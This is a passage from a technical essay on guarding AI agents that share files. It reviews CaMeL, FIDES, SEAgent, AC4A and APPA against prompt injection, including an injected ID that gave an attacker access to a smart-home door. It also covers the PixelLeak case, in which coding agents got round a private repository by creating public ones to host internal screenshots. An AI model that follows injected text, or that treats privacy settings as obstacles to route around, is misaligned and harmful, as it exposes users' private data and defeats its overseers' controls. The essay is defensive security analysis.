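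The form has to offer fixed choices. If the first session could write a free summary, it might copy the attacker's instructions into it, and the second session might trust them because they came from another part of the same system. Anthropic identifies this as a risk when several agents work together. Fixed choices prevent this, but Maria then has to handle any question the form's designer didn't anticipate.

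Fixing the recipient's address isn't enough either, because the auditor is both the source of the untrusted content and the legitimate recipient. If he asks for salaries as well as travel costs, a reply to the right address could still disclose too much. Limiting the second session to the relevant part of the budget keeps the salaries out of the draft, unless Maria approves a form that includes them.

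## Rules based on who may already read a file

Splitting a task between sessions keeps injected text away from private files, but the system must still decide whether a particular person may receive a particular file. A model is poorly suited to this decision because an attacker may have written part of the text it relies on. Ordinary code can often make the decision by checking who can already open the file and where the recipient's address came from.

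The first fact is in the file's access list. The second is harder to establish because a call to a sharing tool doesn't show whether the address came from Maria's request or from a document.

### CaMeL's records of sources and readers

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, uses two models to separate the user's request from untrusted text. A privileged model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but has no tools. Ordinary code then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

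Suppose Maria writes: "Send the auditor the document he asked for on Tuesday. His address is in the meeting notes." The privileged model might produce this program:

```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes, Tuesday")
address = extract(notes, "the auditor's email address")
title   = extract(notes, "the document the auditor asked for")
file    = find_file(title)
share(file, address, role = "reader")
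```

By the last line, the records look like this:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Maria's Drive | everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | the notes | everyone at the meeting |
| `title` | the notes | everyone at the meeting |
| `file` (the budget) | Maria's Drive, under a title from the notes | Maria and the finance staff |

The program is written before any model reads the notes, so hidden text in them can't add a step, such as a second `share`. It can still change the address that the quarantined model extracts. A policy can catch this at the last line, because the auditor isn't among the budget's readers and the address didn't come from Maria. The code then stops and shows her the file, the address and where it found them. If she had typed the address herself, the policy could have allowed the call.

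Without such a policy, the records don't stop anything. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message, but an attacker's text in that message supplied a different ID. CaMeL followed its planned steps exactly and gave the attacker access.

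Fixing the plan in advance therefore protects the order of the steps but not the values that pass between them. Ji and colleagues present this as a way around CaMeL. They don't mention a policy on where an ID may come from when they describe the test, so the result may reflect a missing policy more than a flaw in the design.

### The rule and four requests

For file sharing, a suitable policy is short. In the rule below, `readers(f)` stands for the people who may already read file *f*, and `members(R)` for everyone covered by the recipients *R* once the code has expanded any groups:

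```
to share file f with recipients R:

    if R includes "anyone":
        refuse
    if members(R) ⊆ readers(f):
        allow
    if the user named each recipient in R for this file:
        allow
    otherwise:
        stop and ask the user
```

The reader test is the comparison with `readers(f)`, and the naming test is the check on what the user wrote. Maria's budget has entries for her, for the finance group and for anyone with the link. The code should leave the public link out of `readers(f)` and include only Maria and the finance staff, because a stranger without the link can't open the file, and sending it to him would give him access.

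| Request | Reader test | Naming test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the budget with Omar, a colleague in finance | passes | not needed | allowed |
| Share it with lena@example.net, a client whose address Maria typed | fails | passes | allowed |
| Share it with an address that the assistant found in a supplier's document | fails | fails | Maria has to decide |
| Create a public link | not run | not run | refused |

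Omar can already open the budget, so sharing it with him discloses nothing new. The reader test is more useful when the assistant sends text from a file instead of the file itself. If it emails Omar a paragraph of the budget, the access list doesn't change, but code can still compare the email's recipients with the budget's readers. When the assistant writes in a document or saves to a folder, the recipients are the people who can open it. A web address should count as "anyone", because code can't list who reads a stranger's server logs. The rule would then also have refused the image requests that leaked data from Copilot and ChatGPT.

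The rule applies whether or not the request in the supplier's document is genuine, and the supplier gets the budget if Maria agrees. She can't approve a public link in the same way.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tests a similar rule in a system called FIDES, which labels data by who may read it and whether it is trustworthy. Its permissive policy allows a call if every recipient of the data is an authorised reader. It also allows a call to other recipients if the agent made it in a trusted context, where no untrusted text could have prompted it. Security researchers call this exception "robust declassification". A restrictive policy requires both conditions, so a trusted request can't override the list of readers. Under that policy, Maria couldn't send the budget to Lena even if she typed Lena's address herself.

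FIDES also blocks any message that contains an untrusted link, which a check on recipients alone would miss. However, its test for a trusted context does not check the labels on a call's arguments. Because FIDES can hide untrusted values from the model that plans the task, the context may stay trusted even when the call uses a hidden address from a document. The permissive policy would then appear to allow the same kind of substitution as in the smart-home test. The naming test is stricter here because it checks where the address came from.

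### Groups, look-alike addresses and wrong names

A group can pass the reader test and still cause a leak later if its membership changes. If every member of budget-review@example.com currently works in finance, sharing the budget with that group discloses nothing at first, but anyone who joins the group later will also be able to read it. The code should allow a group automatically only if the group itself is already on the file's access list. If Maria names a new group, the application should show her how many people it contains and whether any are outside the firm. The application usually can't see who belongs to another company's group, and in that case the reader test should fail.

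Look-alike domains fool people more easily than code. An address that differs from the auditor's by one letter isn't on the access list and isn't what Maria typed, so it fails both tests. But when the application then asks Maria about the address, she may mistake it for the auditor's. The application should tell her that the firm has never shared anything with this domain, and show the nearest known address beside the new one. Some domains use letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones, so the code should compare the domains' encoded forms.

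A careless domain check can reintroduce the problem. Ji and colleagues suggest that organisations could check whether an email address belongs to a trusted domain, and their policy language does this by matching text patterns. A pattern that matches "example.com" anywhere in the address also accepts longer domains that contain it, so the code has to compare everything after the @ sign with the trusted domain.

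Names are harder to handle than addresses. If Maria writes "send it to Daniel", the assistant has to look him up, and it may find two Daniels, or an entry that her mail program created from a stranger's email. The record for the address should therefore list both Maria and the contact search as sources. Under a reasonable policy, the assistant accepts the address without asking if there is exactly one match in the firm's directory or among contacts that Maria saved herself. Otherwise, it shows her the full addresses, with each person's organisation, and she chooses. Code still can't detect when the only Daniel in her contacts isn't the one she meant.

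An agent can also share the wrong file. In the meeting-notes example, the file's title also came from the notes. If Maria had typed the auditor's address herself but the agent had still taken the title from the notes, someone could have edited them to replace the budget with the salary spreadsheet, and a check on the recipient alone would have passed. The naming test therefore requires Maria to have named the recipient for this particular file.

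The reader test also has to compare names, roles and end dates. Omar can comment on the budget through the finance group until 31 December 2026. A new entry that made him an editor would increase his rights, and one without an end date would outlast the group's access. Neither entry should pass automatically just because he can already read the file.

### Summaries made from several files

A summary has no access list when the assistant writes it, so the code has to work one out. The safe choice is the set of people who may read every file that went into it:

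```
readers(summary) = readers(f1) ∩ readers(f2) ∩ … ∩ readers(fn)
```

If the assistant summarises the budget, which the finance staff can read, together with a contract that only Maria and the legal department can read, only Maria may read the result, because she is the only person who can read both files. This holds even if the summary uses nothing from the contract. Each extra file can shrink the set of readers but never enlarge it, so an assistant that opens twenty files to answer one question could produce text that only the person who asked may read.

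Researchers call this "label creep". *Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce it by estimating which inputs influenced an output, so that the code can drop the other inputs' labels. With an agent built on the language model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the injected text that had prompted them.

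That is useful for tracing injected instructions, but a miss could be more serious for confidential files. If the method failed to detect that the contract had influenced the summary, the finance staff could receive the contract's contents. Using such estimates to decide when to ask Maria seems safer than using them to send the summary without asking.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the related question of how finely to label the text a model receives. Traditional software can label each variable or file, but a model combines text from many sources. A web agent could label each passage by the website it came from. The paper also suggests graded labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These estimates would need careful use because a bank account number contains very little information but still shouldn't leave the firm.

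Choosing the audience first avoids much of the problem. If Maria says that the summary is for Omar, the application can restrict the assistant to files that he may already read. It then has to tell her which files it left out, or she may unknowingly send him an incomplete summary.

### AC4A's permissions for APIs and browsers

An agent might share files through both a tool server and a browser, and a rule that covers only one route is easy to bypass by accident. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) uses one permission format for both.

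An AC4A permission consists of a resource and an action. Resources form a hierarchy, so `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with the action `read` lets the agent read the calendar for June and for every day in it. When the agent makes a call, AC4A handles it as follows:

1. A function written by the application's developer receives the call and its arguments, and returns the permissions that the call needs.
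2. Another function subtracts the permissions that the user has granted.
3. If anything remains, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user what is missing.

For a web page, a configuration file links parts of the page to the same resources and actions. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A puts a dark box over any part that the agent may not use. The required permission can depend on the page's current contents. In the configuration for Outlook's calendar, for example, the permission needed for the Save button depends on the date in the form.

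The paper doesn't cover sharing with outsiders, and its sample file system has only `read` and `write`, but developers can define other actions. For Maria's budget, a developer could add `share` and put the recipient at the lowest level of the hierarchy:

```
File(budget)::Recipient(auditor@example.org), share
```

The function that works out which permissions a call needs could apply the reader test and return none for Omar. For the auditor, it would return the permission above, which Maria could grant. In a browser, the Send button could require the same permission, based on the address in the sharing window. Maria would have to avoid granting `share` for `File(budget)` as a whole, because a permission on a resource covers everything below it, which here includes every possible recipient.

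Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with two case studies. In one, the agent couldn't view or delete the history of a tic-tac-toe game until the user granted each permission. In the other, it booked a flight using Outlook, the travel website Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent couldn't read July or add an event in June. Even with permission to search for flights, it needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the credit card. The results were the same through the API and in the browser.

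The researchers deliberately triggered many of the blocked requests in the case studies, so the studies show that AC4A enforces the permissions it is given, but not how often it would interrupt ordinary work. The paper reports no benchmark results for either attacks or completed tasks.

Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining the functions and configuration files to be AC4A's most important practical limitation. They wrote a working configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. A redesign could also remove protections, because any part of a page that the configuration doesn't mention stays visible and needs no permission. If Google changed its sharing window, the Send button could lose its protection without anybody noticing.

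Permissions also last until the user removes them. An approval for one change to a calendar therefore covers later changes on the same date, and an approval to share the budget with the auditor would let the agent share it with him again after Maria had removed his access. AC4A can keep the agent from opening the budget, but once the agent has read it, AC4A doesn't track whether its figures end up in an email. Sharma and Grossman describe access control as necessary but insufficient, which seems right.

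### Labels on sharing tools

SEAgent, a framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, tracks the flow of information, but it labels whole tools instead of individual files. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent and agents can't change them. SEAgent records which tools have passed information to the agent. Before each new call, it checks that path against its policies, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

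Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how much harm it could cause, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. Some of the labels from the paper are:

| Tool | Action | Sensitivity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search notes in Evernote | read | high | unfiltered, personal |
| Change who can see an Evernote note | write | moderate | trusted, general |
| Move an item in Dropbox | write | high | trusted, general |
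| Search contacts by name | read | high | unfiltered, personal |
| Send an email | execute | moderate | unfiltered, personal |

"Unfiltered" means the output might contain injected instructions. The high rating for moving a Dropbox item is sensible, since a move can expose a file to everyone with access to the new folder. The moderate rating for sharing a note is harder to defend, because the paper reserves "high" for harm that may be irreversible, and Maria can't take back a copy somebody has downloaded.

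The policy against prompt injection blocks writing or executing at either level once the agent has received unfiltered text from an external tool. Another blocks emails after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

Neither policy depends on who the recipient is. If Maria asks her assistant to find her notes on the audit and share them with Omar, the search returns unfiltered text, and SEAgent blocks the sharing, even though she named Omar and even if he can already read the notes. As written, both policies would also stop an assistant from looking up Omar's address in her contacts and then emailing him. The reader-based rule needs more information about each file, but it can allow these requests.

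### SEAgent's test results

Ji and colleagues tested the policies on AgentDojo, which was also used to evaluate CaMeL and FIDES. AgentDojo gives an agent tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel service. It plants instructions in what the agent reads and counts how often the attacks succeed. The version they used had 74 tools.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded without protection | With IsolateGPT | With SEAgent |
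|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 51.39% | 2.08% | 0% |
| Slack | 84.13% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 10.42% | 1.67% | 0% |
| Workspace | 26.46% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

IsolateGPT, an earlier system, runs each tool in its own compartment. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another benchmark, including instructions hidden in a reference database. Those had succeeded in 50% to 80% of tests against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm.

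A system that blocked every sensitive action would also score zero, so these figures mean little without a measure of how much ordinary work still gets done. That measure comes from a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 52 tools and 214 tasks. SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools, but wrongly flagged 5.13% of those that needed three or more. In a version of the test that combined each conversation into a single request, its share of correct tool calls was higher than the unprotected agent's on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but lower on tasks that needed two (71.34% against 79.27%).

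The 5.13% represents only two tasks. In both, the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change would also let through the kind of text the label is meant to catch.

The labels also don't change while the agent is running, and a file search gets one label for all its results, whether it returns Maria's own notes or a stranger's upload. OpenAI's o1 model produced the first draft of the labels for InjecAgent's 80 tools. Its agreement with human reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 on sensitivity. For example, o1 rated the sensitivity of a tool for opening web pages as low, while the reviewers rated it as moderate. Such an error could exempt a tool from the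 policies, and SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches.

When a policy asks the user, they can answer "Always allow this pattern", and SEAgent then stores a permanent exception for that path between tools. Unless the exception includes the recipient, Maria's approval of one search followed by one email to the auditor could allow the same sequence for any other address.

SEAgent was also tested on a benchmark with several cooperating agents, but without labels or policy enforcement, because the benchmark's simulated tools lacked the necessary details. The results cover task success, the number of user queries, running time and token use, but not how much legitimate work the policies would block among several agents.

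### How much useful work the rules block

The main objection to all these systems is that real tasks often depend on untrusted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent may legitimately need to follow instructions in outside documentation or release selected sensitive information. Conservative rules can prevent it from doing either.

*SPA* (2026) measured the effect of information-flow rules on agents that plan before they read untrusted data. Without the rules, the agents completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks in the best configuration, and only four attacks succeeded, all during the same banking task. Adding the rules reduced successful attacks to zero in 949 runs, but also reduced completed tasks to 29.0%. About 53% of the runs stopped because a plan broke the rules, typically by passing untrusted output to a tool that required more trustworthy input.

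On AgentDojo, the rules look like a poor trade because they prevented four attacks while the agents lost almost half of their completed tasks. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew that the plan couldn't change would concentrate on the values in it, as Ji and colleagues did with the door. How useful the rules are depends on how common such attacks become, which the benchmark can't measure.

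These rules reject input such as an address in the meeting notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests asking the user, which lets the task continue. The paper also cites recent work on planning around untrusted data to reduce the number of approvals needed. For file sharing, the number of prompts should be manageable, because the reader-based rule requires a prompt only for people who can't already read the file and whom the user hasn't named. An assistant that handles a shared inbox for forty contractors would still ask often.

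*APPA* (2026) takes a different approach, partly because compulsory approvals cause approval fatigue. The agent starts a temporary branch of itself to read restricted or untrusted material. The material's restrictions apply only to the branch, which can return only an answer in a fixed format. The main agent then continues as before, much as if it had received the fixed-choice form in the auditor example.

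*APPA* reports that agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks in 6,600 test episodes on a security benchmark and a set of company workflows. None of the attacks succeeded in the 1,320 episodes with the guard on. The tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so the figures don't show that APPA would avoid the losses in *SPA*. With only 1,320 guarded episodes, the true success rate for the same attacks could still be around 0.2%, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

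### Who writes the policies

Someone also has to write the rules, and few users will describe their files in a policy language. Sharma and Grossman summarise two earlier systems that assign this work differently. With Progent, developers write rules for each tool, such as a list of addresses that the email tool may use. With Conseca, a model writes a new policy for every request, using only trusted information such as the user's words, and ordinary code then enforces it. An attacker's document can't influence the policy because the model doesn't read the document when writing it, but the model may still misunderstand what the user wants.

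AC4A can turn a sentence such as "grant access to my calendar for July" into a formal permission, which the user reviews. In its YOLO mode, a model grants whatever permissions the agent seems to need without asking the user. The AC4A paper calls this mode "not secure at all" beyond keeping a log, and recommends it only for experiments or where an audit is enough.

The reader-based rule needs much less writing, because Maria and her colleagues already created the access lists by sharing files. An organisation has to add only rules for public links and a way to record which recipients the user named. However, any mistake in those lists also applies to the rule. If somebody once gave the whole company access to the salary spreadsheet, the rule lets the assistant send it to anyone who works there.

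## Private material exposed through public links

An access list protects a file only where it is stored. An agent that copies the file or takes a screenshot can put the result somewhere many more people can see it. Glow, a security company, reported in *PixelLeak* (29 September 2026) that coding agents had done this with internal screenshots from more than 300 organisations.

### PixelLeak

The agents worked on GitHub, which keeps each project's files in a private or public repository. To change a project, a developer opens a pull request so that colleagues can review the proposed change. If the change affects how the software looks, the reviewers also want before-and-after screenshots.

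In every case Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked. People can attach images to a pull request on GitHub's website, but the agents worked from the command line, and GitHub's command-line tool couldn't do this. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), the agents first tried a private repository in the developer's personal account. When the upload failed or the reviewers couldn't open the images, the agents created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

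| Finding | Glow's figure |
|---|---|
| Images | more than 13,000 |
| Organisations | more than 300 |
| Repositories | more than 900 |
| Cases with images in a repository under an employee's own username | 93% |
| Organisations with developers who used the gitshot tool | about a third |

TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives the exact number of organisations as 343.

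The 93% figure explains why security teams noticed so little. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen, and the agent published images of a utility company's billing records. The agent ran on the developer's laptop and used the developer's personal GitHub account, so an audit of the company's repositories would have found nothing. The images were still online when Glow contacted the company.

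Gitshot is a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, an agent found the tool and used it to work around a missing function. More than 100 public accounts leaked work this way. Screenshots from one account, at a financial services firm, showed a withdrawal screen for a named client. Publishing with such a tool can look like a routine review step because the command need not mention a public repository.

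The most complete leak was at a software vendor, where agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They used it to upload more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features weeks or months from release. Later agents could follow the skill instead of working out where to put an image, so a company in this position has to find and delete the skill as well as the repositories.

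Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, on a version of the game Minesweeper. The agent explained that GitHub fetches images for a pull request without signing in, so images from a private repository would appear broken. It also had to keep everything except the game's page out of the repository. It concluded that it could meet both requirements only by hosting the screenshots elsewhere, and wrote, "so I created a new public repo".

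The agent treated the repository's private status as a technical obstacle rather than a reason to keep the screenshots private. Unlike the leaks caused by hidden instructions, this one needed no attacker. The agent could have told the developer it could not attach the images.

Glow describes this reasoning as representative of agents at many of the affected organisations, but the words it quotes come from its own test. The counts also come only from Glow, which named none of the organisations. According to Mynavi News, it hasn't disclosed how it found or counted the images, or whether outsiders took any. Glow sells security software for employees' computers, which is another reason to want an independent count. It's unclear how many images agents published on their own initiative and how many came from developers who had chosen to use gitshot.

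GitHub has since removed the original obstacle for many users. Mynavi News reports that version 2.99.0 of its command-line tool, released on 1 September, can attach files to pull requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes the function as still missing for private repositories, which appears to be out of date. The new option requires write access to the repository and doesn't work with GitHub Enterprise Server, where agents still have the same reason to look for a workaround. Even where the option works, an agent that loads an old skill may keep publishing images unnecessarily.

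### A guard defined by its effect

A ban on sharing would not have stopped these agents, because they did not change the private repository's access settings. They leaked private content by putting it in a new public place. To do this, they took pictures, created a repository and uploaded files, all of which programmers do every day.

A better guard is defined by its effect: an agent may not make private content readable without sign-in. In outline:

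```
before the agent writes content to a place,
or changes who can read that place:

    if people could read the place without signing in
    once the action is done:

        for each item that the action would expose:
            if the item is not already public:
                refuse
```

The rule applies whether the leak comes from putting a private file in a public place or from making public a place that already holds private files. It also extends the refusal of "anyone" as a recipient to actions that have no recipient.

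| Action | Rule that blocks only sharing tools | Rule based on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add an `anyone` entry to Maria's budget | refused | refused |
| Move the budget into a public folder | allowed | refused |
| Upload a screenshot of a billing screen to a new public repository | allowed | refused |
| Make a private repository public through its settings | allowed | refused |
| Add code to an open-source project, using only public files | allowed | allowed |

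To apply the rule, the application has to determine which items are private. A screenshot or summary has no access list when it is created. The application can treat an item as public only if people could already read it without signing in, or if the agent made it entirely from such material. Under this test, a screenshot of private software is private from the start. The test will sometimes block an agent from publishing a harmless picture, but a person can then upload it by hand.

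The application also needs to know who can read the destination. Services describe this in different ways, but the application can test most of them by requesting the address from a program that isn't signed in. If the content arrives, the destination is public. The application can create a new repository empty, run the test, and upload the screenshots only if the request fails.

Enforcement is harder for a coding agent than for an assistant with fifteen fixed tools. An agent that can run any command can reach GitHub by many routes, so restricting its credentials works better than filtering its commands. The agents presumably used the developers' own sign-ins, which let them create repositories under the developers' names. A token that covered only the company's existing repositories would have prevented this, whatever command the agent tried.

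Glow recommends configuring agents so that they can't work unattended, and giving the security team control of that configuration, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). A developer who is watching may notice the word "public" in a command, but approval fatigue makes this unreliable, so supervision is best used in addition to a restricted token.

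### Claude chats in search results

People misjudge how public a link is. Claude's share function creates a link to a snapshot of a conversation, and anyone with the link can open it. In July 2026, Reddit users searched Google for pages under the address used for shared chats and found many that people had meant only for particular recipients, according to Android Authority's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026).

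Reports differ on how many shared Claude chats appeared in search engines. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* mentions at least 200, while The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* refers to thousands. The pages included CVs, business documents, health information and API keys, according to Digital Trends' *That Claude chat you shared?*. Search engines had also indexed Artifacts, the documents and small apps that Claude makes during a conversation. Some Reddit users claimed to have seen Social Security numbers.

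Digital Trends reports that many users took the share option's wording, "anyone with the link", to mean that a chat would stay out of search results. The phrase accurately describes who can open the chat, but it includes no warning that strangers might find the link through a search engine.

Anthropic told Android Authority that it gives search engines no directory or sitemap of shared chats, and that nobody can guess or discover the links unless users share them. It added that sharing a conversation makes it public, and that third-party services may archive it. Google said that it doesn't control which pages are public, and that site owners can keep their pages out of search results. Both companies suggested the likely cause was that people had posted the links where search engines could find them.

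According to The Decoder, the chat pages apparently lacked a `noindex` tag, which instructs search engines to leave a page out of their results. With the tag, anyone with the link could still have opened the chat. OpenAI had made the same mistake a year earlier and later removed its feature, so the risk was well known. Anthropic is right that the chats were public by design, but its users had good reason to expect the tag.

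Someone other than a link's creator might expose it. A colleague could paste it into a forum, or an agent could include it in a public bug report as evidence of its work. The guard should therefore treat an unlisted link to private material as private too, and block agents from posting it publicly.

### Unlisted, indexed and sign-in links

The word "link" covers three arrangements that differ in who can open the content and how a stranger might find it:

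| Kind of link | Who can open it | How a stranger gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | Anyone who has the address | Someone forwards or posts the address |
| Indexed | Anyone | A search engine lists the page |
| Requires sign-in | Only accounts with access | The address alone isn't enough |

An unlisted link and an indexed one give the same access and differ only in how easily people can find the page. The owner may not control that, since one public post can get an unlisted link indexed without any change to the file's settings. A long random address prevents guessing, but it doesn't help once somebody has posted it.

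In Google Drive, an `anyone` entry with `allowFileDiscovery` set to false creates an unlisted link. An entry for a user, group or domain requires sign-in. If Maria's link to her budget required sign-in and the auditor posted it on a forum, readers would see a sign-in page instead of her figures.

A link that requires sign-in can still give too many people access to a file. A link for a whole organisation may admit thousands of people, including contractors.

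### Over-sharing at the General Services Administration

Staff and contractors at the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property for the federal government, keep about 2.5 million documents in Google Drive. In a limited search, the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found 116 files with sensitive content that all staff and contractors could open, according to FedScoop's *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive*. Lyskawa (2026), in *GSA's Google Drive Left Sensitive Files Exposed, Report Says*, dates the inspector general's report to 27 October 2026.

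More than half of the files contained physical security information, and five contained personal data. The exposed material included Social Security numbers, vendors' prices, and floor plans with details of buildings' vulnerabilities. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, replied that the files had not been exposed outside the agency and that a review of access to them found no sign of malicious intent. Because the search was limited, 116 is a minimum and can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole drive.

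*Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA's Google Drive* (Erickson, 2025), a memorandum issued as an early warning from the same audit, reports that GSA had already advised staff to avoid sharing with "all GSA" or "anyone with the link", and that compulsory annual training repeated the advice. The exposed material included courthouse blueprints and a vendor's full bank account number. Like GSA's guidance, a rule that appears only in an agent's instructions advises against an action without blocking it.

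In 2021, a manager mistakenly changed a folder's sharing settings so that all staff could view its contents and possibly edit them, according to a second-hand account by teiss, a security news site. Newsday, citing The Washington Post, reports that the folder remained overshared for at least four years and that nine of its 15 files were marked as containing sensitive information. Staff had added three items since President Trump's second term began, according to Axios' *Sensitive docs made available to entire agency under Biden, Trump* (2025).

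Whoever added those items exposed them just by saving them there, as Maria's assistant did with the questionnaire in her audit folder. The guard against public exposure wouldn't catch this, because every reader had to sign in. The application can use the same method for large internal audiences by comparing who can read the file before and after the move. If the number rises from four people to several thousand, it would check with the user.

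GSA had also spent $7.8 million on a data loss prevention tool that handled only files of up to 15 megabytes. About a third of the 116 files contained the phrase "for official use only" or a variant, which the tool's search terms missed. GSA couldn't show that it had fully completed any annual review of those terms between 2015 and 2024.

Agents make sharing mistakes more serious even if they never share anything themselves. Few employees would come across one floor plan among 2.5 million documents, but an assistant with an ordinary employee's access rights can search for every floor plan at once.

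### The fields of a public-link guard

An agent should not create public links, but people sometimes have good reason to, for example to publish a job advertisement. The agent can prepare the settings and let a person create the link, knowingly making an exception to the rule about private content. The guard limits the damage if that person is mistaken.

| Field | Setting |
|---|---|
| Default audience | Named recipients who sign in |
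| Role | Reader |
| Expiry | 30 days, or an earlier date that the person picks |
| Search visibility | Off |
| Content check | Must finish without finding anything sensitive |
| Notice to the owner | Immediate, to the owner of the original content |
| Revocation | One step, followed by a test from outside |

The default audience applies when a request doesn't specify one, so it should be the narrowest that works. "Everyone in the organisation" is a poor default, as GSA's folder shows. If a person chooses "anyone", the window should display a notice that people can open the file without signing in and that anyone who receives the link can pass it on. The link should cover a single file where possible, because a link to a folder exposes whatever people add later.

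A public link should grant only the reader role because an editor link lets strangers change the file without identifying themselves. An attacker could also use an editor link to insert hidden instructions into a document that Maria's assistant trusts as hers. Someone who needs to edit the file can sign in.

Thirty days is a judgement, and a firm could reasonably choose seven or ninety. Having an end date matters more than the exact number of days, because it keeps a mistake made in 2021 from lasting until 2025. Drive rejects an end date on an `anyone` entry, so the guard has to store the date itself and delete the entry on that date. If the deletion fails, the link stays open without anyone noticing. A separate daily search for links past their end date would catch this.

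On some services, keeping a shared page out of search results takes two settings. The link should be unlisted, and the page should carry a `noindex` tag in case somebody posts the address. Search engines have to open the page to read the tag, so blocking their crawlers altogether may prevent the tag from working. The tag also works only on search engines that honor it, so it does not replace requiring sign-in.

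The content check is the least reliable field. Labels help only if people apply them, and people often don't. A second report on GSA, covering 11 closed contracts, found documents with missing or inconsistent markings, according to FedScoop's *Government’s landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information*. Glow warns that scanners read text, not pixels, so an ordinary scanner would have missed the PixelLeak screenshots. Text recognition would help with a billing screen, but less with an unreleased design with few words.

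Scanners also miss secrets in plain text, because they mostly look for the formats of known keys and a password in a command looks like an ordinary word. When a developer chose "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saved the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Apiiro, an application security company, found 2,539 plain-text secrets in public copies of that file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Claude was a co-author of the change to the exposed file in 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories.

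The check should be used only to block links. A clean result shouldn't let an agent publish something that came from a private place. If the scanner can't open a file, or the file is over the scanner's size limit, the guard should refuse the link.

Drive sends no email when someone creates a public link, so the guard has to notify the owner itself. The notice should name the file, its new audience, the person or agent that made the change, and the date the link expires. In PixelLeak, most of the new repositories belonged to the developers whose agents had created them, so a notice to the repository's owner would have gone to the developer and not to the company. The guard should therefore also notify whoever owns the original material, in this case the company, through its security team.

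An owner can revoke a link only if they can find it. Claude makes this easy by listing a user's shared chats in its privacy settings, but PixelLeak images are much harder to find. Glow advises companies to examine the personal accounts of everyone who contributes to their private repositories, including former employees. They should also check releases, which are packaged versions of a project, because images attached to a release don't appear in the ordinary list of files.

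Recording every public link when an agent or person creates it would avoid most of this search. A company still can't delete a repository in an employee's personal account and has to ask the employee to do it. After a link is revoked, the guard should request the address again without signing in, because the file may have a second public permission or inherit one from its folder.

### Exposures that revocation cannot undo

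Removing a link stops the original page from opening, but has no effect on copies. The remaining exposure depends on what people or programs did while the link worked:

| What happened before revocation | What remains | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine indexed the page | The listing, and possibly a saved copy | Ask each search engine to remove it |
| An archive saved the page | The archived copy | Ask the archive to delete it |
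| Someone downloaded the file | The download | Ask for its deletion, if the person is known |
| Someone copied a public repository | The copy and its older versions | Ask for its deletion, if the person is known |
| Someone read a password or key | Knowledge of it | Replace the password or key |

The Claude chats disappeared from Google's results soon after the Reddit discussion but stayed in Bing and Brave Search for longer. Someone who checked only Google could have concluded too early that a conversation was no longer available. Saved copies may also remain after a user stops sharing a chat.

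Git, the system that stores a repository's versions, keeps the older ones, so a screenshot deleted from the current version remains in them. In Glow's test, the agent had linked to the images in one particular saved version, so the links could have kept working after an ordinary deletion. To remove the images, the owner has to delete the whole repository or rewrite its history.

Glow advises companies to replace any credentials that are readable in a screenshot. This works for passwords and API keys, but a customer can't easily get a new Social Security number, and GSA can't move a courthouse's grand jury rooms after too many people have seen the blueprints.

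Access records can help an organisation judge how much harm is likely. GSA could review who had opened its files because every reader had signed in. The records for a public link may contain only network addresses, and the owner usually has no records for copies on other websites. An organisation that can't rule out a download should respond as if one had occurred.

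## Blocked attachments and Office macros

The guards described so far control who can read a file, but some files are dangerous to whoever opens them. If Maria's assistant saves a stranger's attachment in the finance team's folder, her colleagues will probably trust it because it appears under her name. The assistant could also send the file to the auditor, who has good reason to open what Maria sends him.

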